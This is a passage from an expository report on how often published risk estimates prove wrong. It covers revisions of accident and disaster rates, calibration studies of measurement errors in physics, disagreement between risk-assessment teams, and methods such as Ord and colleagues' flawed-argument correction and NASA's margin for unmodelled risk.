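Amniocentesis may also have been more dangerous in the 1980s. Tabor and colleagues found more miscarriages when the needle had gone through the placenta, which doctors can avoid more often with sharper ultrasound images and more practice. They also found more among women who had high blood levels of a certain fetal protein before the procedure, but this is not evidence about technique, because those pregnancies were probably in trouble already.

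The most plausible account combines these explanations. The true risk may have been around 0.5% in 1986 and then fallen as doctors' technique improved. A risk of 0.5% is within the trial's range and would not make its result very unlikely. But the later estimates come from women who chose whether to have the test, so some of the fall may reflect differences between those who had it and those who didn't.

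Another randomised trial could establish the present risk, but it would need more than 100,000 women in each group. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an added miscarriage risk of 0.1 percentage points, when about 0.7% of women miscarry without the test. Researchers would also have to persuade women with worrying screening results to let chance decide whether they had the test. Doctors will probably have to keep using estimates from women who chose for themselves whether to have it.

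## Direction, size and frequency of the revisions

Amniocentesis is one of the few cases so far in which the first risk estimate was too high. The table compares the main revisions and gives a range where later estimates differ.

| Risk | First rate | Later rate | Revision factor | Direction | What forced the change | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle loss per flight (managers) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 68 | 1,500 | Up | Two accidents | Yes |
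| Shuttle loss per flight (NASA, 2003) | 1 in 145 | 1 in 67 | 2.2 | Up | An accident and evidence about foam | Mostly |
| Core damage per reactor-year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 2,600 | 3–8 | Up | Accidents | No, depends on the count |
| Reactor shutdown system fails when needed (General Electric) | under 1 in 400 trillion | 5.8 in a million | over 2 billion | Up | Failure records | Mostly |
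| The same system (AEC staff) | 1 in 1,000 | 5.8 in a million | 0.006 | Down | Failure records | Mostly |
| 787 battery cell vents, per flight-hour | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 26,000 | 380 | Up | Two battery failures | No, Boeing changed the design |
| 737 MAX crash per aircraft-year | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 100 | 90 | Up | A second crash | No, one event |
| Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | 0.02 | 0.01 or less | 0.5 or less | Down | Better engines | Yes |
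| Strong shaking in Tohoku, per year | 1 in 30,000 or less | about 1 in 1,000 | 30 or more | Up | An earthquake and old tsunami deposits | Roughly |
| Strong shaking on five national maps, per year | 1 in 475 or 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 30,000 | 0.08–0.4 | Down | Historical records | No, partly an artefact |
| Super-eruptions per year | 1 in 714,000 to 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 2.6–42 | Up | Allowance for missing deposits | Direction only |
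| Impacts of asteroids over 10 metres, per year | 1 in 30 | 1 in 4.5 | 6.6 | Up | Satellite records | No |
| Solar superflares per year | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 130 | 46 | Up | New analysis of stars | No |
| AIDS or HIV from transfusion, per patient | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,150 to 1 in 460 | 900–2,200 | Up | Illness and the first HIV test | Roughly |
| Fatal cancer per sievert | 1.25% | 5% | 4 | Up | New doses and longer follow-up | Mostly |
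| Miscarriage from amniocentesis | 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–0.3 | Down | Better comparison groups | Partly |

Twelve of the sixteen numbers were revised upward. In seven cases an accident, an earthquake or an epidemic exposed the error, and all seven numbers went up. Researchers revised the other nine using failure records, old deposits, telescope data or medical studies, raising five and lowering four.

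About half of the estimates changed by a factor of ten or less. The four largest upward revisions were for the Shuttle managers' figure, General Electric's shutdown system, the 787 battery and transfusions. The original estimates depended, respectively, on a design target, the independence of backup parts, the similarity between industrial and aircraft batteries, and the time AIDS takes to appear, and nobody had checked any of these.

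None of those four figures came with a range, but four other early estimates did: the 1995 Shuttle assessment, the 1975 reactor study, the 2004 count of super-eruptions and the 1986 amniocentesis trial. The later value in each case was inside the range or outside it by a factor of about three at most. Four cases are too few to prove much, but working out a range usually requires examining where the number comes from.

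### Why disasters expose low estimates

Studying only the hazards that caused disasters can make it look as if officials usually underestimate risk, even if they overestimate it just as often. Suppose officials estimate that each of 3,000 hazards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster per year. They are right about 1,000 of them, but another 1,000 are ten times more likely to cause a disaster and the last 1,000 are ten times less likely. Over 20 years, about 181 of the underestimated hazards, 20 of the correctly estimated ones and 2 of the overestimated ones would cause disasters. The estimate would have been too low for 89% of the hazards that caused disasters.

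Disasters are also more likely to reveal large underestimates of risk than small ones. A hazard a hundred times more likely than officials thought would have an 86% chance of occurring within those 20 years, compared with 2% if their estimate were correct.

Overestimates can go uncorrected almost indefinitely. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years without an event at a single site to show that a rate was below 1 in 1,000 per year. The overestimates in the table were found because engine shutdowns, miscarriages and faulty relays are common enough to count, and the earthquake maps covered thousands of sites with centuries of records.

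The fact that most revisions were upward is therefore weak evidence that experts usually understate risk. The largest collections of estimates chosen without regard to whether they later proved wrong come from physics, where researchers measure the same quantities repeatedly and publish a margin of error each time.

### Old and new measurements in physics

A margin of error in physics is usually one standard deviation. If errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, about 95% of results are within two standard deviations of the truth. Experimenters have long known that their results don't follow this pattern. In 1961, Youden wrote in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by "a large multiple of the estimated error".

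*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) gives two examples. Robert Millikan's 1912 oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by only 0.6%, but that was three of his standard deviations. The error came from a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In particle physics, six measurements of one quantity agreed reasonably well until 1973, but more accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has explained why.

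Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 old standard deviations from the old value. The normal distribution predicts that 2% of results will fall that far away. Henrion and Fischhoff found between about 10% and 40%, depending on the quantity, according to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999).

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, repeated the exercise with 340 pairs of old and new measurements from particle and nuclear physics. He kept only pairs in which the new margin of error was at most a quarter of the old one, so that the new value could be treated as the true one. The electron mass accepted in 1961, for example, was 3.3 of its own standard deviations from the 1990 value.

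Between 15% and 30% of the old values differed from the new ones by more than two standard deviations, compared with the expected 5%. About 5% differed by more than four, roughly 700 times the share expected under a normal distribution. Shlyakhter had excluded every pair more than ten standard deviations apart to remove blunders, so the shares in the full record were higher.

Laboratories remeasured the radioactivity of some 200 soil samples from around a former uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, because lawyers wanted to know whether the first results would stand up in court. The errors in these pollution measurements were distributed much like those in nuclear physics.

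Experience did not obviously make stated margins of error more reliable. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) followed successive measurements of the lifetime of a free neutron. The errors shrank over the years, but so did the stated margins, and many results were still off by more than two standard deviations.

### Forty-one thousand measurements

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) has by far the largest collection, with about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The measurements include medical trial results, properties of particles and atomic nuclei, and results from tests in which many laboratories measured the same sample. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements.

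Bailey compared every measurement of a quantity with every other. For two results x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂, he divided the difference by the combined margin:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Results of 10 ± 3 and 20 ± 4, for example, differ by 10 and have a combined margin of 5, so z is 2. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than 2, 3 and 5 combined margins, and the z value that would cover 95% of them.

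| Field | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 | z that covers 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical trials | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

Moderate disagreements were about three to eight times as common as the normal distribution predicts, and extreme ones were tens or hundreds of thousands of times as common. A disagreement shows only that at least one of the two results is off by more than its margin of error suggests. In medicine, though, both results may be right, because two trials can study different kinds of patients.

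Laboratories that measured a shared sample disagreed most, and they did not know the expected answer or each other's results. Physics researchers usually know what earlier teams found, and they look harder for mistakes when their own result is surprising. Bailey found that physics measurements agreed better when they were published close together, which suggests that expectations or shared methods make results more similar. The laboratory comparisons also contained some simple mistakes, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

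Skill reduced extreme errors in only some kinds of measurement. When Bailey selected six leading national laboratories, their measurements of standards such as length and mass had far fewer extreme errors, but their chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, were nearly as prone to them as everyone else's. Extra attention made little difference. Quantities with ten or more measurements had as many extreme errors as the rest. The physical constants had many despite their importance, partly because Newton's gravitational constant is notoriously hard to measure.

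Some of the causes would have been hard to imagine beforehand. Physicists at a large particle collider near Geneva did not know for its first five years that electric trains were affecting their measurements. Current from the railway leaked through the ground into the machine and altered its magnetic field.

### Population and energy forecasts

A published risk rate also resembles a forecast, since people use it to make decisions about future years. Shlyakhter tested two sets of forecasts. In the early 1970s the United Nations projected the 1985 population of 164 countries, with a low, a medium and a high figure for each. In 1983, 1985 and 1987, American government forecasters made the same kind of projections for energy in 1990, covering about 180 parts of the economy each time.

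The forecasters hadn't said how likely the truth was to lie between their low and high figures. Shlyakhter assumed a 68% chance, which makes half the width of the range equal to one standard deviation. Any higher figure would have made the forecasts look worse. The curve he fitted to the errors implies that almost half of the true values were more than two standard deviations from the forecasts, about ten times the share expected under a normal distribution.

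That figure also leaves out the worst errors. Shlyakhter dropped about a quarter of the energy forecasts and 31 of the 164 countries, some of them because of unexpected migration or politically motivated reporting. If he had kept the energy forecasts, the share beyond two standard deviations would have been around 60%. Some of the excluded forecasts may have had ranges too narrow to take seriously, but a user in 1983 couldn't have known which ones to ignore.

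Forecasts made closer to 1990 were somewhat more accurate than earlier ones, but their ranges were also narrower, so the actual values fell outside them about as often. The energy forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low. This is useful evidence about the direction of revisions because every forecast was tested, whether or not anything dramatic had happened.

Laboratory experiments on judgment give similar results. When psychologists asked experts and lay people for a range that was 98% likely to contain the true value of a quantity, the true value fell outside it 20 to 45% of the time, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter. Weather forecasters do much better, since they predict many similar events and soon learn whether they were right. Physicians also estimated their patients' chances of survival reasonably accurately. People who estimate the chance of a reactor accident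 or a super-eruption get almost no feedback of this kind.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

An accident rate of once in 10,000 years is too low to check by observation, but comparing several teams' estimates of it shows how much they disagree. Between 1998 and 2001 the European Union paid for seven teams to assess a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas used to make fertiliser. The teams came from consultancies, government bodies, research institutes and a university. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared their results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

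Six teams calculated yearly frequencies for 11 specified accidents. The seventh only counted how many independent failures each accident would need. The organisers then found that some teams had made different assumptions about the plant, with lengths for one pipe ranging from 5 to 1,500 metres. They set the same lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries for every team, and the teams calculated again. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest in each round.

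| Accident | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| Ship's unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 600 |
| Road tanker ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Truck's unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Median of all 11 accidents | 150 | 44 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as 10- to 100-fold, except for the truck's unloading arm. This slightly understates the spread, which was still above 100-fold for four of the 11 accidents. The spread for the road tanker grew because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold between rounds.

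The remaining differences came largely from the analysts' choices. The teams used different databases of equipment failures, or took different numbers from the same database, and they considered different causes. For the truck's unloading arm, one team included the truck moving by accident and a badly connected flange. It had no data on these causes, so it guessed their frequencies, and its total was about 2 in 1,000 per year. No other team's figure was above 6 in a million.

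Lauridsen and colleagues call the high figure exceptionally pessimistic and point out that without it the spread would be ordinary. They may be right, but it is easy to imagine a driver pulling away with the hose still attached. If the other teams left that accident out because no database listed it, the high figure could be the best of the six estimates. Nobody knows the true rate, so the exercise can't show whether it is.

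The spread among the estimates sets a minimum for the largest error. If two estimates differ by a factor of R, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √R or more. The six teams' estimates spanned a factor of 44, so at least one team was wrong by a factor of 6.6 or more. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5-fold. Any mistake that all the teams shared would be in addition to this.

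The teams agreed much more closely on the ranking of the accidents by likelihood. All six put the rupture of a road tanker among the least likely, and most put the failure of the ship's unloading arm among the most likely. Such an assessment may therefore be reliable enough for deciding which part of a plant to fix first, even when its numbers are too uncertain to compare with a legal limit.

Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems. The participating teams gave error ranges much narrower than the spread between their estimates, so at least some of the ranges were too narrow, as with the measurements in physics.

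### Two seismic studies of the eastern United States

In 1982 the USGS advised the NRC to examine the chance of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. Two groups then estimated how often earthquakes would strongly shake the region's nuclear plants. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study 69 sites, with 11 experts on where earthquakes happen and five on how the ground shakes. The nuclear industry paid its own research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), to study 56 of the sites with six teams of earth scientists.

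Livermore's original estimates were much higher than EPRI's. The laboratory interviewed its experts again in 1992 and 1993. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* reports that the laboratory's mean estimate for the yearly chance of shaking above 20% of the acceleration of gravity then fell by a factor of 5 to 30. NRC's *Issue 194* reports that Livermore's results were still systematically higher than EPRI's for shaking with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The original gap was therefore probably more than fivefold at most sites.

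This drop came from a change in how Livermore questioned its experts, not from a new earthquake. In the 1980s it had sent them questionnaires asking for a (overall activity) and b (the slope) in the Gutenberg–Richter relation, and for the uncertainty in each. A small change in b greatly changes the rate of large earthquakes. If a stays the same and b falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes rises 25-fold. The experts had therefore unintentionally implied that very high rates of large earthquakes were quite possible. In the new interviews, they saw the historical record and then gave the rates of small and large earthquakes directly.

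Their preferred earthquake rates hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank, which alone can lower a mean. For a lognormally distributed rate, the mean is 14 times the median if one standard deviation is a factor of ten, but only 1.8 times the median if it is a factor of three. Livermore's median estimates of the hazard fell too, so other changes, such as newer models of ground shaking, probably also contributed.

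The NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy set up a committee to improve the method. Some sponsors wanted it to resolve the disagreement, but the committee chose to recommend better ways to consult experts rather than determine which study was "correct". When Livermore tried its recommendations at two sites in 1998, the estimated hazard roughly doubled at Watts Bar in Tennessee and fell slightly at the other site.

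Later revisions went mostly upwards. For 29 of the eastern sites, the NRC had used a typical chance of 1 in 100,000 per year that shaking would exceed what the plant was designed for. According to the NRC, preliminary USGS results from 2004 raised this to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new models of ground shaking. In March 2011 the NRC selected 27 reactors for priority review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Design and Seismic Safety Considerations* (2011). PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* describes how EPRI and the two government agencies eventually replaced the 1980s models of the region's earthquake sources with a joint one.

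The estimates for these plants fell by a factor of 5 to 30 and later rose by a factor of 6 or 7, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Either revision alone would give the wrong idea about which way experts tend to err.

### How often a careful estimate fails

No one knows the true rate of most disasters, so none of these collections consists of disaster rates checked against the truth. The physics data show how often stated error margins fail, but physicists can repeat an experiment and vary its conditions, so their margins should be more reliable than those for rare accidents. The forecasts are more like estimates of disaster rates, but the forecasters never said what their ranges meant. The benchmarks cover real accident rates but show only that the estimates disagree.

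Together, these findings suggest that when experts give a 95% interval for a rare risk, the true rate will fall outside it 15% to 50% of the time, rather than the expected 5%. The lower figure comes from physics and the upper one from forecasts. The figure for rare risks is probably in the upper half of that range, because the people who estimate them seldom find out that they were wrong.

Suppose a typical accident assessment gives a 90% range that extends a factor of five either side of its estimate, which makes one standard deviation a factor of about 2.7. If the errors in such assessments were like those in Shlyakhter's physics data, the true rate would differ from the estimate by more than sevenfold in 15 to 30% of them, and by more than fiftyfold in about 5%. The scatter between the ammonia teams' estimates makes errors of this size believable. We can't tell from this evidence how common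 thousandfold errors are, because Shlyakhter discarded the most extreme cases and the famous examples are known for being extreme.

The revisions do not support a general correction upwards. The energy forecasts erred about equally in both directions, and the seismic estimates were revised both up and down. A risk estimate that leaves out whole accident sequences will tend to be too low, but cautious assumptions elsewhere can outweigh the omission, as they did in the AEC staff's estimate of shutdown failures.

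The share of published rates that have been revised would be a poor guide to how many are wrong. If a plant's official accident rate is 1 in 10,000 per year but the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 97% chance that 30 years will pass without an accident, in which case the official rate will probably still be in use.

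## Allowing for the chance that an estimate is wrong

Regulators can't know in advance which published rates are wrong, but they can allow for the chance that any one of them is. Researchers at Oxford developed a way to do this for very small probabilities, such as the chance that a physics experiment destroys the Earth. NASA funded a different method, which multiplies a calculated accident risk by a factor based on the history of rockets and reactors.

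### The chance of a flaw in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The number in the assessment is P(X|A), the probability of disaster (X) if the argument is sound (A). P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a flaw, and P(X|not A) is the probability of disaster if it does.

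Suppose an assessment puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of the disaster if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the stated one. If the disaster happened, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

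Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is extremely low, the extra uncertainty will probably raise it, because nearly any plausible value of P(X|not A) is higher than the stated risk. The correction hardly matters for larger risks. With the same two inputs, the 1975 reactor study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 for a core melt would rise by only about 2%.

### How often arguments are flawed

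Ord and colleagues based their rate of flawed arguments partly on retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. Shlyakhter's physics data, in which about 5% of old values were off by more than four standard deviations, also suggest a higher rate. The rate for a collider safety report could be lower, because over a third of retractions come from misconduct and physicists may check such a report much more carefully than reviewers check an ordinary medical paper.

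An argument can also fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues suggest estimating each separately. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The American bomb designers of 1954 had an adequate theory but left one reaction out of their model, and their Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. To estimate calculation errors, Ord and colleagues start from hospital studies, which imply that 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong. They consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable estimate for risk analysts, who have more time to check.

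Small error rates add up in a long argument. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, based on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

The collider's safety report had a flaw. It relied on cosmic rays causing similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Earth or stars. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that experts can miss an important flaw. But the corrected limit was lower than the original, so this flaw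 had not hidden a danger.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Giddings and Mangano answered with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed:

- Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- Stable black holes could be harmless when cosmic rays create them but dangerous in a collider only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they wouldn't.
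- Even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praise this layering. If each argument independently had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. But a shared cause could make them fail together, as it could with a reactor's backup generators. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake common to all three would raise the chance that they all fail to about 1 in 1,000.

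Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. A risk that small adds almost nothing to the total, which depends almost entirely on the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is.

Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a level of risk people might accept. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, in a world of 6.5 billion people, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

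### Guessing the risk if the argument fails

That conclusion depends on P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest term to estimate. The table shows how much this term affects the overall risk estimate when the stated risk is one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
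| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The result is nearly proportional to the guess until the guess becomes very small. A defender of the collider could say that, even if the safety report were flawed, a disaster would require the machine to make black holes, the black holes to be stable, and the stable ones to grow quickly. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance given the one before, the risk would be 0.1%, which is just within the limit. But nobody has evidence to choose between that figure and 1 in 5, which would make the risk 0.8%, well outside the limit.

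The estimates of P(not A) and P(X|not A) also have to use the same definition of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. If these errors count as flaws, P(not A) is high, but P(X|not A) should be low because most of them don't affect the conclusion. Multiplying a flaw rate that includes trivial mistakes by the probability of X given a mistake that invalidates the argument would overstate the risk.

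The formula works better when there is a record of past failures to fall back on, as there is for rockets but not for collider catastrophes. A sensible value for P(X|not A), the risk if the argument for a low estimate fails, is whatever one would have believed without that argument. For the Shuttle, that could be the rate of 1 in 50 that Feynman thought fair for mature rockets. Someone who was 90% sure that NASA's managers had good grounds for their estimate of 1 in 100,000 should still have put the risk at about 1 in 500.

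Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. In the one-in-a-billion example, someone who gave the argument only a 10% chance of being right would still estimate the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure.

Another worry is that the method would forbid almost everything, since no one can completely rule out that dropping a pencil would cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous harm outweighs everything else. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This is convincing for pencils, but not for a new experiment that could cause harm in a specific, if unlikely, way. The decision about such an experiment still depends on the guessed probability.

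### NASA's margin for unmodelled risk

Spacecraft designers routinely keep some weight and money in reserve, because both tend to grow during development. NASA's rules had no equivalent for the probability of losing a crew. Benjamin and colleagues proposed adding a margin for unmodelled risk, expressed as a multiple of the known risk that a PRA calculates:

total risk = known risk × (1 + margin ratio).

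Their guidelines give five values for a system's first use.

| Margin ratio | Type of system | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with a risk that has levelled off | Shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New system with familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, and open management | Delta rockets |
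| About 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure and no priority for safety, or more pressure but safety first | Atlas rockets, and the Shuttle if its later improvements had come early |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, no priority for safety, and hierarchical management | Shuttle, with some support from reactors |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, and safety well behind cost or schedule | Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

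Most of the evidence comes from launch failures. Among 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1999, about 28% of each system's first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Benjamin and colleagues tracked the failure rates of the three rocket families in the table over successive groups of ten failures. Atlas, for example, had its first ten failures in 19 flights, a rate of 53%. The rates fell quickly at first, halving about every 40 flights, and then more slowly.

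Benjamin and colleagues attributed the fast early decline to unmodelled risks, which engineers fixed as each one caused a failure, and the slower decline to gradual improvement in known risks. By this account, the total risk at first was about ten times the known risk for Soyuz and Molniya, about three times for Atlas, and about equal to it for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The guidelines still give a system like Delta a margin ratio of 1.

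This evidence has a serious weakness, because nobody had carried out a PRA for the early rockets and Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the "known" risk from later flights. Their ratios therefore measure how much the rockets improved, which may differ from how far a risk assessment would have been wrong. The researchers also found that other ways of analysing the launch data gave significantly different early failure rates, some higher and some lower. Even the Shuttle's factor of five compares the reconstructed risk with a PRA that nobody had made at the time.

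Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the true core-melt rate for reactors was 4 to 10 times the figure in the 1975 study, an early probabilistic risk assessment. The factor of 4 comes from counting the three best-known accidents, and the factor of 10 from counting only the first two, over about 4,000 reactor-years. Because the second count ends at an accident, Chernobyl, it tends to overstate the rate.

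They also used data on reliability growth, the improvement that usually follows when engineers fix faults found in service. Early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rates in electrical and aircraft equipment, and up to 6 times in army equipment. They halved both figures to allow for better technology, leaving factors of 6 and 3. The original figures were the largest improvements in each set of data, so typical factors would be lower.

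### A system that passes before the margin and fails after it

NASA's System Safety Handbook (2014) gives an example with a limit of 1 in 100 on the total risk of loss. If the margin ratio is 4, meaning that unmodelled risk is four times the known risk, the known risk must be no higher than 1 in 500. A new spacecraft whose probabilistic risk assessment gives 1 in 250 would be well within the limit on known risk alone, but unmodelled risk would add another 4 in 250, bringing the total to 1 in 50, twice the limit.

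With a margin ratio of 1, the same spacecraft would have a total risk of 1 in 125 and pass, but with a ratio of 2 it would have a risk of 1 in 83 and fail. The result can therefore depend on whether someone judges the time pressure to be mild or moderate, and managers who are in a hurry may be reluctant to say so.

According to *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements*, Boeing and SpaceX struggled for years to meet NASA's limit of 1 in 270 for the chance that a mission would kill or permanently disable someone aboard. For SpaceX's first crewed flight, in 2020, NASA calculated a risk of 1 in 276, about 2% below the limit. A margin ratio of only 1 would have doubled that risk to 1 in 138, and the spacecraft would have failed to meet the requirement unless NASA had already allowed for unmodelled risk when it chose the limit.

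### Limits of the margin

The five values rest mainly on four launch vehicles, which differed in technology, time pressure and management all at once. These are too few cases to show which of those differences mattered most, or whether the same multiples apply to a chemical plant. NASA's handbook describes its example as meant to "illustrate a method and manner of thinking", and allows other values where there is better evidence. The margin is also a best estimate, so the true risk could easily be higher.

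The correction can only raise the risk. It would have made the AEC staff's overcautious estimate for a reactor's shutdown system even worse.

Multiplying by a fixed ratio also leaves a very low estimate very low. A margin ratio of 9 would have raised the Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000, still only about 1/150 of the rate at which NASA lost Shuttles. Benjamin and colleagues rule out using their ratios this way. The ratios apply only if the known risk is consistent with thorough PRAs of similar systems that have a long operating record, and if the analysts didn't knowingly leave out important hazards.

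The justification for using a ratio is that fixes for known hazards often reduce unknown ones. After Columbia, for example, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also revealed damage from tiny meteoroids. But a designer can lower a calculated risk by adding a backup pump without making an overlooked flood any less likely. The formula from Ord and colleagues handles that case better, because the risk from a flawed argument doesn't shrink with the stated risk. For a stated risk of one in a billion, the largest NASA margin gives one in 100 million, while their example gives one in a million.

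### Comparing an estimate with a limit

Adding a margin still leaves a single number to compare with a limit. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) call it "too simplistic" to take a risk estimate at face value and compare it with a threshold, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*. Both support using PRA for complex systems, and Dezfuli had also worked on the NASA margin.

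One reason they give is that the limit can influence the estimate. Analysts have limited time and tend to stop refining a model once the result looks good enough. If the result is too high, they may look for more safety features to count, including some that barely work. In the ammonia-plant exercise, six competent teams' estimates for the same accident typically differed 44-fold, so an analyst could often meet a limit by making only defensible choices.

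The NRC once required every American nuclear plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It set no official target for core damage frequency, but most plants reported figures well below the level they believed the NRC wanted. The plants may have been that safe, but we can't tell from the reports alone.

Youngblood and Dezfuli also object to treating failure rates from other equipment as fixed. A valve's low failure rate reflects the standards people followed in building, testing and maintaining it. An analyst who uses that rate for a new system is in effect promising that its operators will meet the same standards. Boeing used a failure rate from other equipment for the 787's battery.

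A PRA can also miss accident sequences. Youngblood and Dezfuli compare a PRA of a new system to estimating road deaths by listing all the ways people might crash, without any accident statistics. They consider it a best case if the PRA describes the system once its early faults are gone, as some engineers hope, because repairs can introduce new faults and some unmodelled risks may never go away. For example, the change to the Shuttle's foam made it more dangerous after more than 80 flights.

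They would keep the limits, which show how much risk an agency will accept and how rigorous the analysis needs to be, but use the model in reverse. Engineers would start from the limit, work out how reliable each part must be to meet it, and decide how to achieve and check that reliability. If four subsystems shared a limit of 1 in 500 equally, each could fail at most once in 2,000 missions. If nobody can test a subsystem well enough to support that figure, the designers know it needs a backup or a larger safety margin.

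Youngblood and Dezfuli also recommend investigating every anomaly in testing or flight, including those that did not come close to causing an accident. Where there is too little evidence to choose a single probability distribution, they suggest trying a range of reasonable ones. If all of them put the risk on the same side of the limit, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If some put it above the limit and others below, the decision-maker should know that the estimate can't show whether the risk is within the limit.

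NASA managers went further in March 2026, declining to give a probability of failure before Artemis II, a mission to send four astronauts around the Moon (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, said that new rockets had succeeded on only about half of their first flights, and that a programme with regular launches might fail about 1 time in 50 on its second or third. He placed Artemis II between the two. His failure rate for first flights is higher than the rate in Benjamin and colleagues' data, in which 5 of 19 failed.

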